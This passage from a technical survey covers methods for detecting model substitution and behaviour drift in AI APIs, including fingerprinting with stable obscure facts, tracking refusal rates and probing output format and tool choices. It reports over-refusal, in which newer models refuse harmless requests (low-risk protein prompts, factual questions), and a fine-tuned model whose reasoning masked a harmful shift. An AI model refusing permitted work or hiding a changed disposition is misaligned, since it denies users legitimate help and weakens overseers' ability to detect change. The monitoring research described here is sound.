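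When the number of questions is fixed, a tester can also estimate a model's ability more precisely with questions it passes about half the time. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of the estimate as one divided by the square root of the total information. For 100 questions, the standard error is 0.2 at a 50% pass rate and 0.46 at 95%.

In a richer version of the model, a question's information also depends on its *discrimination* $a$, which sets how steeply the pass rate rises with ability. The information becomes $a^2p(1-p)$. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this version to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so two questions with the same pass rate could differ in information by up to about a hundredfold.

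### Choosing questions by pass rate

A tester who monitors a single endpoint can ask each question ten times at an ordinary temperature and keep those that the model passes three to seven times. This screen keeps 89% of questions with a true pass rate of 50% and 7% of those with a true rate of 90%. The true rate need not be exactly 50%, because a question with a rate of 30% or 70% still provides 84% of the maximum information. The tester should collect fresh answers for the baseline, since some questions will have passed the screen by luck and will score closer to their true rates when asked again.

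A tester who has answers from many models can choose questions that suit the whole group. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) first discards questions on which the models hardly differ, then ranks the rest by how much information each gives, summed over all the models. An adaptive test instead chooses each question to suit one model. It estimates the model's ability, gives it the most informative question for that level, updates the estimate and repeats.

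Careful selection helps most when the test is short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that on three of eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

The choice also depends on uncertain estimates of each question's difficulty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) ranks questions by how informative they are, once using the best estimates and once averaging over their uncertainty. The two rankings correlated at +0.28 for models at the 25th percentile of ability. At the 75th percentile the correlation was −0.40, so questions that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other.

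Even a well-chosen question becomes less useful as models improve. If a model's ability rises by two units, it will pass a question 88% of the time that it used to pass half the time, and the question will provide only 42% as much information as before. After a rise of three units, the question will provide 18% as much. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) handles this during training by choosing questions whose difficulty is close to the model's current ability. Someone monitoring an API has to find new questions after each large upgrade.

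### Comparing answers instead of scores

A 50% pass rate can mean that one model, at an ordinary temperature, may get a question right in half of its attempts, or that about half of the models with a given ability would get it right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used data in which each model answered each question once at temperature 0, so a 50% pass rate there has the second meaning. Any one of those models might give the same answer every time.

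Comparing each answer with the model's earlier answer to the same question can reveal a change even when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated that tests of 40 questions could separate 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models by ability on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark, yet they still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 questions.

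The noise in these comparisons depends heavily on how the tester scores the answers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same endpoints again, the median disagreement was 2.8% on a benchmark scored by a stable classifier and 25% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA scoring program measured text similarity, so small differences in wording could move an answer's score across the threshold.

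One endpoint's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those it gave two months earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected resampling to change only 2.0% of answers, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. Their conclusion depends on 2.0% being the right figure for that endpoint, since 33.6% is not far above the 25% median for unchanged endpoints.

### Facts that a model always answers the same way

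Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) goes further and selects questions for their stability. Fang, Feng and colleagues designed it in *KBF* (2026) to check whether a relay serves the advertised model. They looked for facts obscure enough that models disagree, but not so obscure that the reference endpoint's own answers vary. The tester only checks whether answers match the reference's, so a wrong answer that the reference keeps repeating is as useful as a right one.

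The reference endpoint helps to write its own probes:

1. **Generation.** The tester asks the reference for lists of specialist facts with numerical values in 15 fields, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages. Each becomes a fill-in-the-blank question, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C.
2. **Contrast with a cheaper model (optional).** A small model, by default Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same questions. The tester drops those on which it agrees with the reference.
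3. **Stability.** The tester asks the reference again with different settings, including a temperature of 0.7, and keeps a question only if all the answers agree. Each field has its own tolerance: 3 °C for boiling points, 10% for half-lives and none for years.
4. **Self-calibration.** The tester asks the reference all the surviving questions once more and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones.
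5. **Audit.** The tester sends the same questions to the relay, usually ten per request, and counts the mismatches.

Fang and colleagues tested whether boundary facts behave as intended by generating common, boundary and too-obscure facts for each of four reference models and asking all four models about them. On common facts, other models matched the reference's stored answers 78% to 96% of the time, so these facts do little to tell the models apart. On boundary facts, other models matched 44% to 79% of the time, while the reference matched its own stored answers 84% to 93% of the time. On too-obscure facts, the reference matched its own stored answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

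### From mismatches to a decision

Self-calibration only estimates the reference's error rate, and the estimate could be too low by chance. KBF therefore uses a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that would still give at least a 1% chance of so few mismatches. It raises an alarm if, at that error rate, the chance of at least as many mismatches as the relay produced is below 5%.

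GPT-5.4 had 317 probes and a self-disagreement rate of 1.6%, or about five mismatches, which gives an upper bound of about 4.1%. The alarm goes off only if the relay produces at least 20 mismatches, or 6.3%. An honest relay that also averages five mismatches would almost never reach 20.

The calculation treats the probes as independent, although Fang and colleagues acknowledge that errors within the same request may be correlated. The wide margin between 5 and 20 gives some protection against this, but only repeated tests of honest endpoints can show whether the margin is wide enough.

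### Swaps between 16 production models

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 production models from eight families. KBF detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions, meaning those where the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged endpoints. In September 2026, they built new probe sets for 28 endpoints, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and again had no false alarms. With none in 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%.

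KBF was less reliable when the substitute was better than the advertised model. It missed 13 of the 85 upgrades, ten of them with GPT-4.1 nano as the advertised model. A stronger model knows many of the facts at the edge of a weaker model's knowledge and gives the same correct answers. All 13 misses also involved small probe sets (at most 115 questions) with upper bounds above 10%. This weakness matters little for catching a relay that cuts costs, but a tester who monitors a cheap model could miss an official upgrade.

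In May 2026, building probe sets for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. A single audit cost at most $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

Fang and colleagues simulated mixed routing with stored answers, drawing the answers to each request of up to ten questions from either the reference model or a substitute. With two rounds of questions, a paired version of the test reached 95% power when a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the model pair. For substitutes in the same class as the advertised model, the required share was 22% to 55%.

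### What each screening step adds

Fang and colleagues also tested KBF with common facts instead of specialist ones. Over the same number of generation rounds, specialist topics yielded 1.7 to 3.5 times as many usable probes and separated the models better in 10 of 12 pairs. Most of the common facts passed the stability screen but failed the contrast screen, because Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer.

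To test the two screens, they drew 100 random sets of 200 probes from stored answers and counted how many detected each substitution. These are the pairs they describe in detail:

| Advertised model → substitute | Screen removed | Detections with both screens | Detections without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stability | 99 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → GPT-5.4 | Stability | 95 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
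| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → DeepSeek-V3.2 | Contrast | 95 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → GPT-5.4 | Contrast | 95 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

No set raised a false alarm on the reference itself, with or without the screens. The stability screen lowers the reference's error rate, so fewer mismatches are enough to raise an alarm. The contrast screen removes facts that most models know.

The choice of contrast model can matter too. In a separate comparison with up to 400 probes, Phi-4 worked as well as Qwen3.5-9B. With Llama 3.1 8B as the contrast model, KBF missed the swap from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 in all ten trials, although it caught that swap in seven of ten with no contrast screen. The Llama screen left fewer than 200 probes per reference, so the smaller sets may partly explain the worse result.

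### Five methods under six settings

Fang and colleagues compared KBF with four other methods under six settings to see how well substitution tests tolerate an honest relay's own prompts and settings. The other methods were LLMmap's eight questions, IRIS's random sequences, Model Equality Testing's comparison of longer answers, and ZeroPrint, which measures how much a model's answers change when the tester slightly rewords the prompt.

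The first setting used a temperature of 0 and no role prompt. The others added role prompts, such as customer support or medical triage, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and two also added retrieved documents. For each setting, the researchers tested five honest endpoints and ten substitutions.

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Detections in 60 substitution trials |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
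| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

KBF's own developers ran this comparison, and they had to adapt some of the other methods, for example by choosing a new threshold for ZeroPrint. The settings also suit KBF because it screens its probes for stability when settings change. Model Equality Testing tests for any difference between two distributions of answers, and a new role prompt creates a real difference. Many of its 29 alarms are therefore false only if the tester wants to ignore such changes.

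IRIS was also at a disadvantage because it works best at a temperature of about 1, and no setting went above 0.7. Even in a separate test without added role prompts, Fang and colleagues recorded 4 false alarms in 16 trials (25%), compared with the 1.7% that IRIS's developers had reported. The 30 honest trials also reuse the same five models, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate endpoints would. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but KBF's lead is large enough that its tolerance of ordinary role prompts is probably real.

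However, KBF raised two false alarms in a further 80 honest trials with different prompts. Both were for GLM-4.7-Flash, which gave inconsistent answers on 16% of probes during calibration. KBF also raised a false alarm when a system prompt instructed Kimi K2 to give approximate answers.

### Stable answers hide small changes

A question that a model gets right half the time is sensitive to small changes in ability, but its answers also vary when the model hasn't changed. Asking about a stable boundary fact avoids most of that variation, but reveals only changes large enough to replace the stored answer.

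KBF's stability screen tends to remove near-ties, questions whose top two answers are almost equally likely. In the version used for the ablations, the reference model answers each question once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and the question passes only if all three responses agree. A question with two equally likely answers at 0.7 passes 25% of the time, while one whose top answer has a 95% share passes 90% of the time. The surviving probes therefore tend to have a large gap between the stored answer and its nearest rival, which a small shift in the logits will not close.

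The alarm threshold also makes small changes hard to detect. In the GPT-5.4 example, an update that raised the mismatch rate from 1.6% to 4.6% would set off the alarm only about 10% of the time. It would have to raise the rate to about 7.4% to set off the alarm 80% of the time. Even replacing one model with another can produce a change close to this limit. In the hardest of the 155 substitutions to detect, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the mismatch rate was only six to seven percentage points above the reference's own error rate.

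The tests on quantized models show the same effect. Fang and colleagues sent KBF's probes to nine endpoints run by other providers, some of which stored the weights of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8 or 4 bits. KBF flagged none of them. Fang and colleagues then applied McNemar's test, which uses only the probes that matched in one round but not in the other. If nothing has changed, switches in each direction should be about equally common. The test found differences at four of the nine endpoints at the usual 5% level, and at two after a strict correction for running nine tests.

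An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a reference has 16 mismatches among 346 probes during calibration. At another provider, 15 probes that used to match no longer do, and 3 that used to mismatch now match, which makes 28 mismatches. KBF would raise an alarm only at about 37, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.8%. Stable facts can therefore reveal some small changes if the tester compares them one by one, but this also raises more alarms about differences between providers that KBF was designed to ignore.

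The results over time are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues retested all 16 models against their March 2026 baselines and found no significant change in the first seven weeks. By the ninth week, Qwen3.5-397B's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, an increase they reproduced on the official API, and Llama 4 Scout had narrowly crossed the alarm threshold. When they retested 11 endpoints in September, ten still passed, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

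This stability makes probes reusable for weeks or months, which keeps audits cheap. But nobody outside the providers knows how many of the passing endpoints had received small updates, so a pass means only that these answers had not changed much. The same limit applies to the relays that Fang and colleagues audited in the field.

### Shared mistakes and missing answers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of 1,400 factual questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, to estimate how many weights a closed model has, on the theory that a larger model can store more facts. The middle tiers separated models best. On the third tier, accuracy ranged from near zero for open-weight models with under a billion weights to 97% for the largest. Most models passed the first tier, while median accuracy on the seventh was about 8%. The sixth tier helped separate the strongest commercial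 models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 67% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 20%. This fits item response theory, which predicts that harder questions are better at distinguishing more able test-takers.

The size estimates are unreliable. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found a scoring error in the first version and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting for both lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, then changed the scoring, removed 89 ambiguous questions and published wide ranges instead. An incorrect answer key matters much less to KBF, which needs only a repeatable answer.

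Li's comparison of mistakes is more relevant to detecting changes. He took rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which he takes to share the same weights, did so 56% of the time. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. This supports KBF's use of repeated errors, since separately trained models rarely make the same mistake about an obscure fact.

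It also shows why the stability screen is necessary. Even two services that probably share weights gave different wrong answers almost half the time. Li asked each question only once per model, so his data can't show how much of that disagreement is self-noise. Many of his comparisons are also based on few shared errors, between 7 and 71 for successive versions of the same model.

Refusals make it harder to test what a model knows. On the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 percentage points lower. Li attributes most of the gap to a greater tendency to refuse, though he can't prove that the newer model still knows the facts.

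KBF has the opposite problem, because it excludes answers without a usable number from both the mismatch count and the total. If an update made a model refuse half of the probes but left its other answers unchanged, the mismatch rate would stay the same and KBF would probably miss the update. A tester can detect such updates by also recording how many probes receive a usable answer and counting a sharp fall as a change.

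## Refusals and output format in before-and-after comparisons

An update can make a model refuse requests it used to answer, or add text around its answers, without changing its knowledge. Users tend to notice these changes because they interrupt work or break software. The best-known evidence comes from comparing versions of the same commercial models from two different dates.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

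*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, so the researchers already knew the models had changed and were measuring how. They sent the same prompts to each version at temperature 0.1. The last column of the table shows how often the two versions' final answers differed.

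| Task (number of prompts) and score | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June | Answers changed, GPT-4 / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000), correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% | 62.6% / 59.9% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500), correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% | 67.6% / 77.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100), answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% | 16% / 6% |
| Opinion survey (1,506), answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% | 79.2% / 27.5% |
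| Programming (50), code runs as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% | 50% / 20% |
| Multi-step questions through an agent (7,405), exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% | over 80% / over 80% |
| US medical exam (340), correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% | 12.2% / 27.9% |
| Visual puzzles (467), exact match | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% | over 60% / over 60% |

Much of the change came from how the models followed instructions. The prompts for both math tasks included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, but in June it usually gave only the answer, and its average response to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. In a separate test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently wrote "[Yes]" instead of the "[yes]" required for scoring.

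On the sensitive questions, the share of changed answers equals the net change for both models, so all the switches within each model went in the same direction. For GPT-3.5, six questions switched from refusal to answer and none switched back, which gives a p-value of 3%. Comparing only the total number of questions answered, 2 and 8 out of 100, gives a p-value of about 10%. A tester who stores each answer can therefore detect a shift that is unclear from the totals alone.

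Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey to measure how much its answers varied without an update. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, far less than the 27.5% between versions. Without similar figures for the other tasks, it is harder to tell how much of each difference came from the update.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

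Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities during months of expensive initial training, and that cheaper fine-tuning determines which of them it displays in response to a given prompt. Zou, who co-wrote the study, also told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

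The first version of the study's prime task asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. In their revised results, GPT-4 correctly classified 97.6% of primes and 70.4% of composites in March, and 2.4% of primes and 99.8% of composites in June.

Even the March score on composites may not reflect much arithmetic. About two thirds of the composites in the range tested, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they are composite. Only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 of these, and the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite".

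Both versions would therefore score about 50% on an equal mix of primes and these harder composites, so an accuracy test would show no change even though nearly every answer had flipped. A tester who compared individual answers would have caught the update about 95% of the time with a single prime. To find out whether the model had become worse at arithmetic, the tester would need both primes and composites, including composites without obvious factors.

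The code task has a similar problem. In June, GPT-4 began putting Markdown code markers around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only, and the programs failed when submitted with the markers. Chen and colleagues later removed the surrounding text and tested the programs again. The last column below shows the estimated number of problems a tester would need to detect the change with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming the tester knew the exact March rate and the direction of the change.

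| Model and scoring | March | June | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as delivered | 52% | 10% | about 8 |
| GPT-4, surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | about 45 |
| GPT-3.5, as delivered | 22% | 2% | about 20 |
| GPT-3.5, surrounding text removed | 46% | 48% | about 3,900 |

Checking the format revealed the update with far fewer coding problems than checking the quality of the code did, but GPT-4's format score moved in the opposite direction from its code quality. A tester can keep both scores, using the format score to detect a change and the quality score to judge whether the code has become worse. The format score also matters if a user's software runs the output without cleaning it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can break such software even when the model's capability is intact.

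### Why borderline requests should move first

Refusing can be treated as a choice between two options, so the refusal rate changes most on borderline requests, where the two are almost equally likely. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.7, which raises their natural logarithm by about 1. The refusal rate rises from 50% to 73% on a request the model used to refuse half the time, but only from 95% to 98% on one it almost always refused. The table gives the number of answers needed to detect a shift of this size in either direction, under the same assumptions as before.

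| Refusal rate before the update | If refusals become more likely | If refusals become less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 70 | about 230 |
| 50% | about 27 | about 27 |
| 95% | about 230 | about 70 |

Requests that the model usually answers are better for detecting stricter behaviour, and those it usually refuses are better for detecting looser behaviour. Requests that it answers about as often as it refuses are useful for detecting both.

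Developers also have a reason to train models on harmless requests that look risky. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies openly compete to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and training for this would probably change the odds of refusal most when a harmless request looks risky.

The calculation assumes that an update changes the odds equally for every request, but a new policy on one topic could turn reliable answers into reliable refusals without affecting borderline requests on other topics. A suite therefore needs to cover several topics and report results for each separately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a related problem when fine-tuning two small open-weight models on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour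 did not move, although two of them shifted clearly.

### How often refusals flip without an update

Borderline requests also give noisy results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

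Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests received more than one label over five runs. Some of this variation came from the labelling. For Qwen 2.5, inconsistent judging accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed. The results also depended on which judge was used, with labels changing on 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B under one judge and 27% under another.

A tester who compares one old answer with one new answer will see fewer changes than this. Larsen's averages imply that, if the model had not been updated, the two answers would get different labels on at most 3% to 7% of requests at temperature 0, and at most 7% to 15% at temperature 1. A suite of 100 such requests could show up to 15 changes by chance at temperature 1. Chance changes would tend to go in both directions, whereas an update that makes the model stricter should produce mostly new refusals.

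Most of these requests were not borderline. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83% of all answers, and its decisions were more stable on requests with explicit words such as "hack". Its decisions on requests for copyrighted text were much less stable. For 89% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, probably because the model treats them as neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. A suite of such requests would be more sensitive than Larsen's full set, but would also have more self-noise.

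Larger commercial models can also refuse inconsistently. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model version asked to rate the reliability of pseudo-scientific claims at temperature 0 refused on some runs and gave a score on others. Another model refused a claim in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version always gave it a score of 25 through the API. A baseline recorded through a chat interface therefore cannot be used for checks through an API.

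### Refusals in successive versions

Refusal rates can rise or fall between versions. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more.

Weidener and colleagues sent identical prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, which makes their study the most useful comparison for probe design. Their benchmark, RefusalBench, contains 141 protein-design prompts in groups of three. Each group repeats nearly the same task with proteins from a low-risk, a borderline and a high-risk source. The researchers sent each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and recorded the most common label.

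Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on the prompts, while Opus 4.7 added 23 refusals and reversed none. Such a lopsided result would be extremely unlikely if nothing had changed. A tester who picked 16 of the 141 prompts at random would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 23. That estimate ignores self-noise, and the tester would still need repeats to confirm the switch.

The difference between refusal rates on high-risk and low-risk prompts fell by 65% in Opus 4.7, without better detection of the high-risk ones, so refusals of low-risk prompts must have risen. The researchers classified these prompts as harmless, but the prompts may have been close to the model's own threshold for refusing. Labels in a public benchmark don't show where that threshold is, so testers have to find it by sampling each model's answers.

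A change in refusals may also come from outside the model's weights. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusal pattern of Anthropic's models to the whole system through which users reach them, which can include a separate content filter. A refusal probe can detect a new filter that blocks its prompts, but the answers alone may not show whether the filter or the model has changed.

Not every new version changes which requests it refuses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour differed less between generations of the same model family than between families. It compared overall rates for only a few generations, so some requests may still have switched from refused to answered, and others from answered to refused.

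A model can also change while its API name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes tests of how chatbots respond to a user's delusions. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Another team had run the August test, so a difference in procedure could explain part of the reversal. It is less likely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates.

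Resold access is another source of change. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some harmfulness scores from resellers were lower than those from the official services, and others were much higher.

### Building a suite from both sides of the line

Published tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, provide a starting point. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", or stop a computer program, which a model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill".

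OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts across ten categories that look risky but are safe. It also has 600 toxic prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a manually filtered subset of 962 of the safe prompts, which is more practical for someone who pays for each request.

XSTest may be too easy for current models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions this concern. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), o1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 93% and 94% of the harmless prompts.

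A tester can turn such a pool into a suite as follows:

1. Select candidates from both sides and from every topic. Requests for song lyrics or a rude birthday toast can supply mild borderline cases.
2. Screen them like questions of middling difficulty, keeping those that the model refuses three to seven times out of ten. Use the same route and settings as in the later checks.
3. Add smaller groups that the model nearly always answers or nearly always refuses.
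4. Record a fresh baseline for all of them.
5. At each check, count new refusals and new answers separately for each group and topic.

If refusals rise on both safe and unsafe prompts, the service has probably become more cautious in general, whereas a rise only on safe prompts means it has become worse at telling the two apart. A single refusal rate across all prompts would rise in both cases, so separate rates are needed to distinguish them.

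The system prompt must stay the same in both runs. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their prompts, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but the rates of three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points.

Rewording a prompt can make results depend less on one phrase, but it doesn't create independent evidence. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviours and paraphrased each question six times. For each behaviour, he treated the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units.

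Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide a change. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Until that share reached 90%, the model's answers with reasoning on looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share rose. The result comes from one small model that was changed deliberately, but it is a good reason to run refusal probes with reasoning on and off where the service allows it.

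### Scoring partial refusals

Many answers fall between a refusal and full help. A model may give general advice but leave out the main step, or answer a safer version of the question. Weidener and colleagues use five labels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Across their 19 models, direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of answers, or 47.3% if partial compliance and unusable responses are included. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels it counts.

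A score that only records whether the model refused can miss a change completely. Suppose a model gives 40 full answers, 5 partial answers and 5 refusals before an update, and 25, 20 and 5 afterwards. The refusal rate is 10% both times, but a chi-squared test on all three labels gives a p-value of 0.2%.

The definition of a refusal also has to specify whether redirecting the user counts. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the classifier counted an answer as engagement when the model directed the user to support services instead of complying. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instructed its judge to count a polite refusal that redirects the user as a refusal. The same answer could therefore be classed as engagement in one study and as a refusal in the other.

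Some automatic scorers can't reliably detect refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier trained to spot harmful text will label a refusal as safe, so it cannot tell whether the model has refused a harmless request. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" takes little compute, but it may miss refusals written in a new style. GPT-4's refusals changed style in 2023, from paragraphs of explanation to a single apologetic sentence.

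Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase search over the first 600 characters of each answer with the majority verdict of three AI judges. The two methods agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.3% of 150 cases, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase search missed. For frequent checks, a tester could run a phrase search on short answers, then have a judge read full answers if the search signals a change. The judge should rescore the stored baseline answers at the same time, because an update to the judge could otherwise look like a change in the model.

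### Why strict formats magnify small shifts

Software that reads a model's output often accepts or rejects it as a whole. A JSON parser, for example, rejects an otherwise correct record if it is missing a bracket or begins with "Here is the result". One different token can therefore turn a success into a failure, and if two tokens were almost equally likely, a small shift in the model's probabilities is enough to change which one it produces.

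Small risks also add up over a long output. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of following the format. The whole answer is then valid 82% of the time. If an update lowers each token's chance to 99.8%, the answer is valid only 67% of the time. A tester who looked at one such token would need thousands of samples to notice the difference, but would need only about 48 complete answers.

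The update in this example narrows each token's lead over its rivals by about 0.7 logits. A border input shifted by the same amount would reveal the change in about 54 one-token answers at temperature 1, or about five at 0.1, compared with 9,600 tokens for the 48 long answers. The example also assumes that every token shifts in the harmful direction, which makes the change easier to detect with the format probe. Format probes are therefore better as regression prompts than as general-purpose canaries, except when an update changes a formatting habit outright.

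Developers who use a model inside a larger program have good reason to test whether its responses match the exact format that program expects. The agent in Chen and colleagues' study searched Wikipedia and expected each model response to follow a set pattern. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not follow the pattern, so the agent returned an error message. GPT-4's exact-match score of 1.2% that month may therefore reflect the agent's parser more than the model's knowledge.

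Combining instructions can make a format probe more sensitive. GPT-4 was about as good in June as in March at adding a comma after each word, and at capitalising every letter. When a prompt asked for both, its score was 9.2 percentage points lower in June. Testing each instruction separately would have missed most of this change.

It helps to keep the raw output and record several results from it, such as whether the JSON is valid, has the right fields, fits the length limit and contains correct values. A parser that quietly repairs errors protects the user but removes evidence of a change. If the service forces every output to match a JSON schema, a validity check will almost always pass, so the tester has to check the values instead.

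Testers can also measure the style of ordinary answers without setting a strict format. *You've Changed* compares the distributions of linguistic features in two samples of text. Its statistical test could distinguish five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B from one another. This shows that simple features can separate different models, but not that they can reveal a light update to one model.

The wording and layout of a request can affect the content of the answer as well as its format. Kaplan recounts that Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found harmful answers to unrelated questions in 0.68% of cases. The rate doubled when the prompts asked for structured data. A refusal suite that uses only ordinary conversation may therefore miss a change that appears when an application asks the same question in JSON.

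### Tool choices as probes

Many applications let a model call tools, such as a calendar or an email service. The model returns the name of a tool and its arguments, sometimes with no other text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool to check which model an endpoint serves.

Each AgentProv probe gives the model a simple request and several tools that could all carry it out, such as three calendar services. The tools have descriptions of similar length, and their order changes at random between requests. No choice is wrong, so the result depends on the model's preferences, as it does when a model is asked to pick a random number or colour.

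The standard suite has 20 probes, and the tester sends each one 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the endpoint under test. Failing to call a tool and making a malformed call each count as separate outcomes. The test then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of shares:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\varphi_k^R - \varphi_k^S\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\varphi_k^R$ and $\varphi_k^S$ are the shares of each outcome for probe $k$ at the reference and at the endpoint under test. If the reference splits 60–40 between two tools and the other endpoint splits 40–60, that probe adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to $T$, up to a constant factor. As in logprob tracking, the tester then compares $T$ with its values for random splits of the pooled answers, but splits each probe's answers separately.

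AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well, so tool choices were no better than text at separating these models. Replacing the tools' names with random strings did not affect the results on 12 of the models, which suggests that the models' tool preferences do not depend only on familiar brand names.

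The advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five small models without changing their weights. They tried a single space, a short standard sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The table shows how often each method wrongly reported a different model.

| Method | False alarms in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 |
| LLMmap's questions, adapted for this test | 3 |
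| RUT, a test based on the reference's token probabilities | 8 |
| Model Equality Testing | 10 |

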